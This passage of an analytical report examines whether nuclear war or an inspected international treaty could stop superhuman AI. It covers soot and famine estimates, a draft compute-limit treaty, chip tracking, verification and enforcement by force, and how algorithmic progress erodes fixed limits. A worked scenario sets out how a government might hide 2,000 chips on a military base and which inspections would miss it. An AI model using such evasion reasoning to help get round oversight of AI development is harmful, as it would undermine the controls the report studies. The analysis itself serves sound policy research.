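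The figure of five billion deaths may also be too high because it assumes so many detonations on cities. Xia and colleagues assumed 4,400 in the largest war, while the National Academies assumed only 400 in or near cities. Those 400 would produce about 14 Tg of soot if soot rises in proportion to the number of urban detonations, or about 30 Tg if it rises in proportion to their explosive power. This rough calculation suggests that 150 Tg is a worst case rather than a forecast, although a government that deliberately attacked cities could produce far more than 30 Tg.

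### A few weapons

One small weapon used away from a city would leave almost all of the world's power grids, farms and data centres untouched. Most of the damage to AI development would come from panic. Most insurance policies exclude nuclear war, so shipping companies might avoid the region, and investors might delay expensive projects. AI developers would probably lose months, or a year or two if a severe recession followed.

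A few weapons could do much more harm if aimed at the chip industry. TSMC's most advanced fabs are mostly in a handful of science parks along Taiwan's west coast. Destroying them would have similar effects to the invasion discussed earlier, but would probably kill more engineers. ASML assembles its most advanced lithography machines in one Dutch town, Veldhoven. If a weapon destroyed that site too, surviving fabs could keep using their machines but could not easily replace them, and the delay might exceed ten years. Nobody fighting a small nuclear war would have an obvious military reason to attack both places.

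### India and Pakistan

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill tens of millions of people if they attacked each other's cities. It would wreck power, transport and hospitals in the places hit. Neither country makes leading AI chips, but Indian engineers design many chips for foreign companies, and their deaths would slow new designs. The factories that make leading AI chips and most of the data centres used for frontier AI would be intact.

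The effect on AI would therefore depend largely on how much soot the war produced. In Xia and colleagues' model, after a war that produced 5 Tg of soot, the United States could easily feed itself by ending food exports and using half of its animal feed as food for people. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import much of their food and would need exporters to keep selling. At 47 Tg, food supplies in the United States and China would fall by about 80%, despite the same use of animal feed. AI development would stop in both countries, even if neither was bombed.

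A war that produces 47 Tg of soot would be hard to fight with today's arsenals. It takes 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each, but the National Academies estimate that India and Pakistan have about 330 weapons between them. The Academies' scenario has only 20 small detonations in or near cities, which would produce about 1 Tg of soot, scaling down from Xia and colleagues' 5 Tg case. The most likely effect on AI is a delay of a few years at most, caused by higher food prices and a global recession.

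### The United States against Russia or China

A full nuclear exchange would almost immediately stop AI development on anything like today's scale. The world's largest clusters of data centres are in Virginia, around Beijing and in London, according to Stoutland and colleagues, and all three areas would be likely targets. Many leading researchers live in San Francisco, London and Beijing. A war between the United States and China would probably begin over Taiwan, so the chip factories there might be destroyed before the nuclear exchange started.

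Taiwan and South Korea could escape the bombs in a war between the United States and Russia, but their chip factories would still lose most of their customers, their imported gas and the European engineers who service their machines. Loss of fuel would make everything else harder. A 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment found that ten missiles with multiple warheads could destroy about two-thirds of American oil-refining capacity.

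Food might be scarcer than chips. If the soot reached 27 Tg, close to the upper end of the rough calculation above, food supplies would fall by a third in the United States, 60% in China and 80% in Russia. At 150 Tg, all three countries would lose about 99% of their food supplies.

Trade could fail even in countries that no bomb hit. Chan et al. (a different team from the one that studied automated AI research) argue that even a limited war might include attacks on ports and other trading chokepoints. Countries would then run short of fuel, fertiliser and medicine as well as food. In their model, expected deaths peak at 250 to 550 detonations, a range that includes the US–China war in the table.

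### Why advanced chips would return late

A modern fab can cost more than 20 billion dollars, and its owner recovers the money by selling chips worldwide. One of ASML's most advanced machines contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that fabs use to print circuits, and much of the very pure quartz for making silicon comes from one small town in North Carolina. Survivors could replace any one of these suppliers with enough time and money, but replacing hundreds at once, with fewer engineers and a much smaller market, would take far longer.

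They could begin with chips from older fabs, which use simpler machines and exist in many countries. But older chips would make AI extremely expensive. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, chips from 20 years ago give about 1/3,300 as much computing for the same money. A country that could make only those chips would have computers good enough to run a power grid long before it could afford to train a frontier model.

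Twenty to forty years seems a reasonable guess for rebuilding the chip industry once the wider economy had recovered, based on the industry's history. About 70 years passed between the invention of the transistor in 1947 and the chips that trained the first large language models. TSMC, which Taiwan founded in 1987, took about 30 years to become the world's leading chipmaker. Like TSMC's engineers, post-war engineers would know that the technology works, but they might not be able to buy machines from abroad.

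### What the survivors would have

Written knowledge would survive much better than factories. Textbooks, patents and research papers on AI are stored in thousands of libraries and on thousands of computers. Chipmaking is harder to recover from documents because much of it depends on experience that engineers never write down. If most of TSMC's engineers died, survivors with all of the company's manuals would still have to repeat a lot of trial and error.

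Trained models would survive too. People around the world have already downloaded many capable models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and running it takes a small rack of processors and about as much electricity as a few homes. A model that could answer questions about medicine, farming and engineering might help people rebuild, as long as they had working hardware.

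Some countries would also have large numbers of chips, because Australia, Brazil and others in the Southern Hemisphere have data centres far from the most likely targets. If one of them had 50,000 modern processors and enough electricity, it could complete the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier in six months instead of three. It probably wouldn't do so while people were hungry, and the processors would gradually fail. But, as with the loss of Taiwan, the war might come too late to prevent superhuman AI if AI systems could already do most AI research.

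### How fast economies recover

Researchers published more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war between the 1950s and the 1980s, and Stoutland and colleagues review the main ones. Most predicted recovery. In 1973 Dresch and Baum estimated that American output would return to 80% of its earlier level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded in a 1987 review that an economy could recover from a large attack in a few years.

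These estimates usually assumed that courts, property rights and markets would keep working. A 1982 report from the Cato Institute gave reasons to doubt this, because a war could destroy bank records and make money worthless. It suggested that recovery would take 40 or 50 years, if it was possible at all.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was even more pessimistic. In 1987 it modelled how industries depend on one another and simulated an attack on the American energy industry with 240 weapons, less than 1% of the US arsenal at the time. In the simulation, the fuel shortage stopped transport and therefore food deliveries. Most Americans starved, and the survivors lived in "near-medieval" conditions for decades. The US Defense Department rejected the result and said the country could recover from an all-out war in two to four years.

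The MIT approach is the better guide to chipmaking, because a chip factory can stop for lack of one chemical or machine. Its exact results are less useful today because power grids, farms and computer systems have changed a lot since 1987. Nobody has done a comparable study of the modern world economy.

Some places have recovered quickly from war. West Germany's output passed its pre-war level by the early 1950s, and Hiroshima had regained its pre-war population by the end of that decade. But both had help from places that the war had damaged less, and survivors of a full-scale nuclear war might have nobody to help them. Recovery after Rome's decline was much slower. The city had perhaps a million people at its height, and no city in western Europe was that large again until London around 1800.

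If the American economy took 9 to 50 years to recover and the chip industry took another 20 to 40, a full-scale nuclear war would delay frontier AI by roughly 30 to 90 years. These figures are inferences, and the true range is wider. Recovery could be faster if East Asia was not bombed and the war produced little soot, or much slower if billions of people starved.

### Extinction, stagnation or delay

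A nuclear war would certainly prevent superhuman AI if it killed everyone, but the evidence is against extinction. Even in Xia and colleagues' scenario with 150 Tg of soot, there would be enough food for more than a billion people. Australia would do far better than most countries because its wheat would survive the cooling, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined several kinds of collapse and thought extinction very unlikely even if 90% of people died, because survivors would be scattered and could live on leftover supplies while they learned to farm.

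The models leave out some dangers, including epidemics, fighting over food and the combined effects of cold, radiation and ultraviolet light. These could kill many of the people who survived the famine. To cause extinction, they would have to kill every group on every continent and island, including people who already live by fishing or small-scale farming.

Permanent stagnation would also prevent superhuman AI. Survivors might never industrialise again, because people have already burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. But survivors would have some advantages over the people who industrialised the first time. Huge amounts of coal remain, some of it close to the surface, and ruined cities would contain more refined metal than anyone had in 1800. Survivors would also know about electricity, germs and fertiliser.

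The historical evidence on whether survivors could rebuild is inconclusive. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that a group that lost it could invent it again. The Industrial Revolution began only once, and no global industrial society has collapsed, so there is less evidence that people could repeat it.

Repeated wars might be the most plausible way for stagnation to last. The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, decades before anyone could build a frontier model. A recovering world would probably go through a similar period of having nuclear weapons but not frontier models, and another war could destroy its chip industry. Repeated wars would prevent superhuman AI forever only if every recovery ended in a war before superhuman AI arrived.

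A long delay is much more likely than extinction or permanent stagnation. In the worst case, it could last centuries. If the population fell to 1.4 billion and then grew by 1% a year, it would take about 175 years to reach 8 billion again. Making advanced chips might not require that many people, but it would require enough to support thousands of specialised companies. The delay could be longer if survivors blamed advanced technology for the war and refused to rebuild it, or shorter if a country that escaped the war developed AI quickly to dominate the others.

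### Which wars pass the four tests

To prevent superhuman AI, any of these wars would have to start before it arrived. The use of a few nuclear weapons, or a war between India and Pakistan, would probably fail the other three tests. Neither would remove anything essential to AI unless someone attacked the chip industry or the fires produced far more soot than is likely with current arsenals. The United States, China and other countries could continue the work, and the disruption would end within years.

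A full nuclear exchange would clearly remove essentials for building superhuman AI, since chips, electricity, money and skilled people would all be lost at once. It would come close to stopping development everywhere, because even a country that no bomb hit would lose its chip suppliers and much of its trade. But it probably wouldn't stop development permanently. To do that, it would have to kill everyone or leave all the survivors permanently unable or unwilling to rebuild, and there is no good evidence that even the largest war would do either.

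## How an international ban with inspections would work

Unlike a war, a ban could stop superhuman AI without destroying anything. Governments would need to limit something that every developer needs and foreign inspectors can count. Chips are the obvious choice because few companies can make them.

The most detailed plan for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe if anyone builds it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They called their numbers best guesses and left many details to unwritten annexes. They also conceded that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign it.

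The draft treaty would forbid superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Superhuman AI could be much less capable than that. But nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues set the training limits low enough to stop development before AI could automate AI research. If the treaty worked, it would therefore prevent superhuman AI as well.

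The ban probably wouldn't prevent superhuman AI forever, because its designers don't want it to. The treaty has no end date, but Scher and colleagues would let governments lift it once safety researchers had a years-long record of success, which could take decades. Many other supporters also want a conditional ban. In the 2026 conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues noted that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe and strong public support for developing it.

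### Who would join first

The United States and China would join first, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These figures are rough, but because developers elsewhere could catch up, a treaty between the two countries would eventually have to cover all the others.

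The two founders would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. It would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and classifying research. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

Other countries would have a practical reason to join, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the treaty. Taiwan's chip factories make it essential to the treaty, but China claims Taiwan as Chinese territory and would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites although it is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

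### What developers could still train

The treaty limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can at least estimate the amount of computation in advance, and inspectors can check it.

| Training compute | What developers could do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Train without asking anyone |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Train with approval and monitoring |
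| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing, unless they had an exemption |

The upper limit is about a 300th of the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run described at the start. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, since anyone can copy the ones that developers have released, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

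A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list. One American and one Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, before it began. The inspectors could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The Technical Body could also grant exemptions for applications such as self-driving cars and medical systems, even above the upper limit.

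### Which chips countries would have to declare

Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia processor that the treaty uses as its unit. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s by calculating how long a small cluster would need to break the training limit. They assumed an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is optimistic. Sixteen of them would take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or roughly two years, to reach the upper limit. Larger clusters would reach it much sooner, but they are easier to find.

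| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find | Target for registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

The last target conflicts with the treaty, which gives members 120 days to locate and gather all their covered clusters. The two-year figure is more believable for the smallest clusters, but these hold only a small share of the world's AI chips. Most of the rest are in relatively few large data centres.

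Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

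The same system would cover new chips from production onward. Inspectors would watch the factories that make processors and memory, follow the chips through packaging and sale, and see them installed in a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty.

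### How inspectors would find the chips

Verification, or checking that other members obey a treaty, would begin with sales records. The few companies that design AI chips, make them and build them into servers have records of recent buyers, which governments could demand now. Even a secret government project has probably bought chips from an ordinary supplier at some point.

Records are much less useful once chips enter the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the number is near the top of that range, the smuggled chips could fill several of the world's largest data centres. China also has a growing chip industry, and foreign inspectors would need access to its factories before they could trust its figures.

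Satellites can already find large data centres, which have electrical substations and big cooling systems and give off a lot of heat. A single H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city. The transmission lines show up even on commercial satellite images, and burying them would take a long time and be visible too. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s this way.

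Electricity data can also point to a data centre disguised as something else. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might visit all of them to check that none contained a data centre. A visit would usually show whether one did, because rows of servers and industrial cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside. On-site inspection needs no new technology, but inspectors have to know where to go and the host country has to let them in.

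Intelligence agencies already collect intercepted messages, informants' accounts and reports on smuggling networks, and they could contribute these. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance. However, agencies may hesitate to share what they know if it would reveal how they learned it, so the Technical Body would need to keep secrets well enough for rival governments to trust it.

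Whistleblowers could reveal things that satellites can't see. A data centre needs engineers, electricians, cooling technicians and researchers, and some of them might believe that the project could kill their families. The treaty would forbid retaliation, cancel any contract that required silence, and offer asylum to informants and their relatives. Governments could set up reporting channels quickly, but it is much harder to predict whether anyone in a closed military project would dare to use them.

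### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a chip doesn't show whether its owner is using it to train a new model or to run an old one. The treaty allows running old models, so inspectors would need a way to tell the two uses apart. This part of verification needs the most development.

In one fairly simple method, inspectors could replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. This would hinder training more than use, because training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. The distinction is becoming less clear, though, because when a model learns from its own attempts at problems, most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is much like ordinary use.

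Inspectors could also check the developer's account of the work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat short parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. They could catch a false record without repeating the entire run, but they would need trustworthy chips and a way to protect the developer's secrets.

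Engineers could eventually build monitoring into the chips themselves, perhaps with a way to switch them off remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that monitoring able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress over the next year, but hoped engineers could adapt existing chips within one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

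Mauricio Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance, which variously use features of the chips, separate monitoring devices or people. They thought states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools. Until they do, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres. If that wasn't enough to rule out forbidden training, the chips would have to remain off.

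Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Anthropic's figures on how much of its own research AI now does make that assumption look doubtful. A treaty signed now might therefore also have to limit how people use existing models. Those limits would be much harder to verify, because a chip used for forbidden research may look almost the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

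### Which research the treaty would restrict

Limits on chips would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computation. The treaty therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
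- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring, but members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

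To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

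Based on these numbers, inspectors would probably notice if a company moved its whole research department to a secret project, but they would be much less likely to notice three people working on a new idea with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small groups working on alternatives to today's methods would be hard to detect. The research ban is therefore the weakest part of the verification system, even though the limits on chips depend on it.

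### Who would inspect and settle disputes

The Technical Body would run the routine inspections, but the United States and China would not have to trust it. Each would also run its own verification programme, using its intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would have to give both countries everything it learned.

If a member suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the member could ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

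The main weakness of this procedure is the council's consensus rule. As long as the United States and China were the only members, either could veto an inspection on its own territory, and the accused country would also have a say in choosing the inspectors. The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the treaty. The system would therefore be much stricter with smaller countries than with the two most able to build superhuman AI.

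*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and chips but gives no country a veto over inspections. Its council has 15 members, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and can approve an inspection by simple majority. Neither China nor the United States could block an inspection alone, which might make both less willing to join.

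### An undeclared data centre

Suppose a member government hides 2,000 H100s on a military base. They cost about $60 million, a small sum for a large country. With cooling and other equipment, they use about three megawatts, roughly as much as a medium-sized factory. At the speed assumed above, they could exceed the treaty's upper limit in six days but would need nearly five years to complete the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier.

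Sales records might reveal the site first. If the government bought the chips legally before the treaty, auditors could find that a supplier's accounts list 2,000 chips that don't appear in any register. They would probably miss chips that came from smugglers or from a domestic factory the government controlled.

Satellites would be less useful. Intelligence agencies can probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but this one is much smaller, and a military base already has power lines, guards and large buildings. Three megawatts would not stand out in regional electricity data either. Monitoring devices inside declared data centres would not detect chips kept elsewhere.

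People are the more likely source of a leak. The project would need researchers, and interviewers might notice that several researchers had left their old jobs without a convincing explanation. A technician might contact a foreign government, or an intelligence agency might intercept a message about the site. If the evidence was good enough, another member could ask for a challenge inspection. The chips would be hard to remove unnoticed within 24 hours, but if the base was in China or the United States, the host could veto the visit. A veto would be suspicious, but it would not prove that the base contained chips.

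Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If sales records, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret site in a given year, and were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Over two years it would be 94%. These percentages are illustrative, and real methods aren't fully independent, because a government good at keeping secrets would probably defeat several at once.

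The site's small size makes it hard to spot by satellite, but also slow. A government in a hurry would need ten or a hundred times as many chips, which would make it much easier to catch. This is the best reason to think inspections could work, as long as nobody finds a way to build superhuman AI with a few thousand chips.

### What would happen to violators and non-members

Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, the treaty would allow what it calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the target had signed the treaty.

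The draft sets limits on such attacks. The attacker would have to use no more force than necessary, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was over. It could not take territory or try to overthrow the government. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review each action afterwards.

A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would also remain a possible target. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could go further and install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

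### Whether enforcement could start a war

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They defend the use of force in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book.

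Yudkowsky and Soares argue that force would rarely be necessary, because a government that understood superintelligence would not want to build it, just as it would not want to kill its own citizens. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, but it has not used them. Some leaders might still think AI had a 95% chance of making them rich and powerful and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think even these leaders would hold back if the major powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. If deterrence failed, they believe saving humanity would justify limited military action, "or even war" if the other country escalated.

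The objection to enforcing a ban with military strikes is that a strike meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. Intelligence about a hidden data centre could easily be wrong, especially because the same chips can be used for a hospital's software or a forbidden training run. The country under attack might not believe that the strike was limited, and a treaty's promise not to retaliate would not bind a country that had never signed it. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, but many international lawyers would deny that training a model counts as one. If the target had nuclear weapons, a mistaken strike could lead to nuclear retaliation.

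MIRI replies that governments that came to fear superintelligence might attack each other's data centres even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give them inspections, deadlines and sanctions to try first. This is a good argument for a treaty if governments are already that frightened, but it is weaker if they are not, because the treaty would then create a new duty to confront violators.

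Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for limited force. Eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The strike may not have caused the war, but it didn't settle the conflict. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

How much risk is worth taking depends mainly on how dangerous the suspected project is. Suppose that intelligence reports are right half the time, that a real project has a one in ten chance of producing superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Leaving the site alone then carries a 0.5% risk of extinction, or an average of 40 million deaths among the eight billion people alive today. If a strike had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would cause an average of 50 million deaths, so striking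 would be slightly worse. If superintelligence were almost certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, leaving the site alone would cause about 400 million deaths on average, and the strike would look far better.

These numbers are all invented, and they leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse than a war with survivors. But they help explain why people who agree about the risk of war can disagree completely about enforcement.

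Threats to enforce the treaty would be most convincing against countries without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, and least convincing between the United States and China. The treaty would therefore hold between those two only while both preferred it to a race. If enforcement led to a nuclear war between them, the war might delay superhuman AI longer than the treaty would have.

### A ban with a higher limit

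Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a less restrictive design in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also limit any AI system to running at 10²⁰ operations per second, about what 100,000 H100 chips can do. Chips would need regular electronic permission to keep working. Developers would face much stricter legal liability for highly intelligent, general-purpose systems that could act on their own.

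Aguirre's limit would be much easier to verify. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors could concentrate on large sites that satellites can already find, and leave universities and small companies alone. The cap on speed also covers the use of finished models, which MIRI's thresholds mostly leave out, so it would prevent a company from running enormous numbers of copies of a model as a single research system.

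The disadvantage is a much smaller margin for error. Aguirre's cap is about three times the training run described at the start, so companies could keep building models at roughly today's scale and improving their methods. If superhuman AI needed less than 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could build it without breaking the limit on training. MIRI's lower limit would make that much less likely, but governments would have to find far smaller clusters and stop much research that is now legal.

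## How long a ban could hold as AI methods improve

A ban on large training runs would prevent less each year, because better methods let developers train better models without exceeding the limit. Better chips make a forbidden run cheaper and easier to hide, and newer techniques let developers spread one run over many small sites or improve a model after training it. Even if every government obeyed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, within a few years somebody might legally train a model as good as today's best.

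### How fast methods are improving

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach a given ability, or by how much more ability they get from the same compute. The first measure is more useful for judging a ban because it shows how soon developers could reach a forbidden ability with a legal amount of compute.

The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar figures. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year. Another team found that the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

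Epoch AI's researchers reached a higher figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assumed that a model's capability equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from 12 of Meta's Llama models, used it to work out *b* for many other models, and measured how fast *b* rose. Each year's rise had the same effect as multiplying training compute by six, but the plausible range was twofold to fiftyfold, largely because 12 models are too few to determine *k* precisely.

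In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, instead studied how quickly developers can match an ability that somebody else has already reached. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, he found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

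Catching up is usually easier than going first. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, and they can use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model BERT with 3% of the compute.

Scher's method is sensitive to a few unusual models, and his estimates for different test scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on these tests, and that newer models often score higher by computing for longer when people use them. The critic still expected the compute required to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

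Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article giving its writer's personal views, compares these studies and estimates a tenfold improvement each year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. The writer thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. No single figure is reliable, but nearly all the evidence points to a severalfold improvement each year.

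### When a fixed limit would stop working

The largest published estimate of the compute used to train a model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's limit. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *r* each year, a developer who stays within the limit can match that model after ln 500 ÷ ln *r* years. If *r* is 3, that is about 5.7 years.

| Yearly improvement | What the estimate measures | Time to close a gap of 5 | Time to close a gap of 500 |
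|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | Quality of methods, leaving out distilled models | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 5 months | 1.5 years |

The table includes the smaller gap because the largest model isn't necessarily the most efficient one. OpenAI's GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, and performed about as well. Scher and colleagues also note that some models close to the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above the limit they propose. One was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at the slowest rate in the table, developers could legally match a model like that within a year or two.

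These times are for matching abilities that already exist, and superhuman AI may need much more compute. If building it with today's methods would take 100 times the compute of the largest model so far, the gap would be 50,000-fold. Closing it would take about ten years if methods improved threefold a year, or six years at sixfold. The 60-fold rate would be misleading here because it depends partly on learning from stronger models, and developers who had caught up with the best existing model would have no stronger one to copy.

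The limit itself might also slow progress. All of these estimates come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Some methods help much more at large scale, so some of the apparent improvement in methods may come from using the same methods in bigger runs.

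*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models of different designs and sizes. Its most important comparison was of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The study estimated that all the improvements of a decade might have made very small models only 20 times as efficient, compared with 22,000 times in earlier research that ignored scale.

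At 10²³ FLOP, the study's results imply an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year, which would close a 500-fold gap in nearly eight years rather than 5.7. This estimate is rough because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of that scale, and left out post-training, which has produced many recent gains.

The study found that progress comes in jumps. The switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. A ban might therefore seem to be working for years until a single discovery undermined it. Scher and colleagues also worry about this, since inspectors might get little warning.

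### How many chips a forbidden model would need

Better methods also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. The table below assumes, as before, that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, which is half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column shows how long the chips would take to match the largest model after methods had improved threefold a year for three years.

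| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Same ability three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | 7 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days | 2 days |

The first example of a training run used a more cautious figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and at that rate everything would take two and a half times as long. But newer chips are faster than the H100, so a project could use fewer of them.

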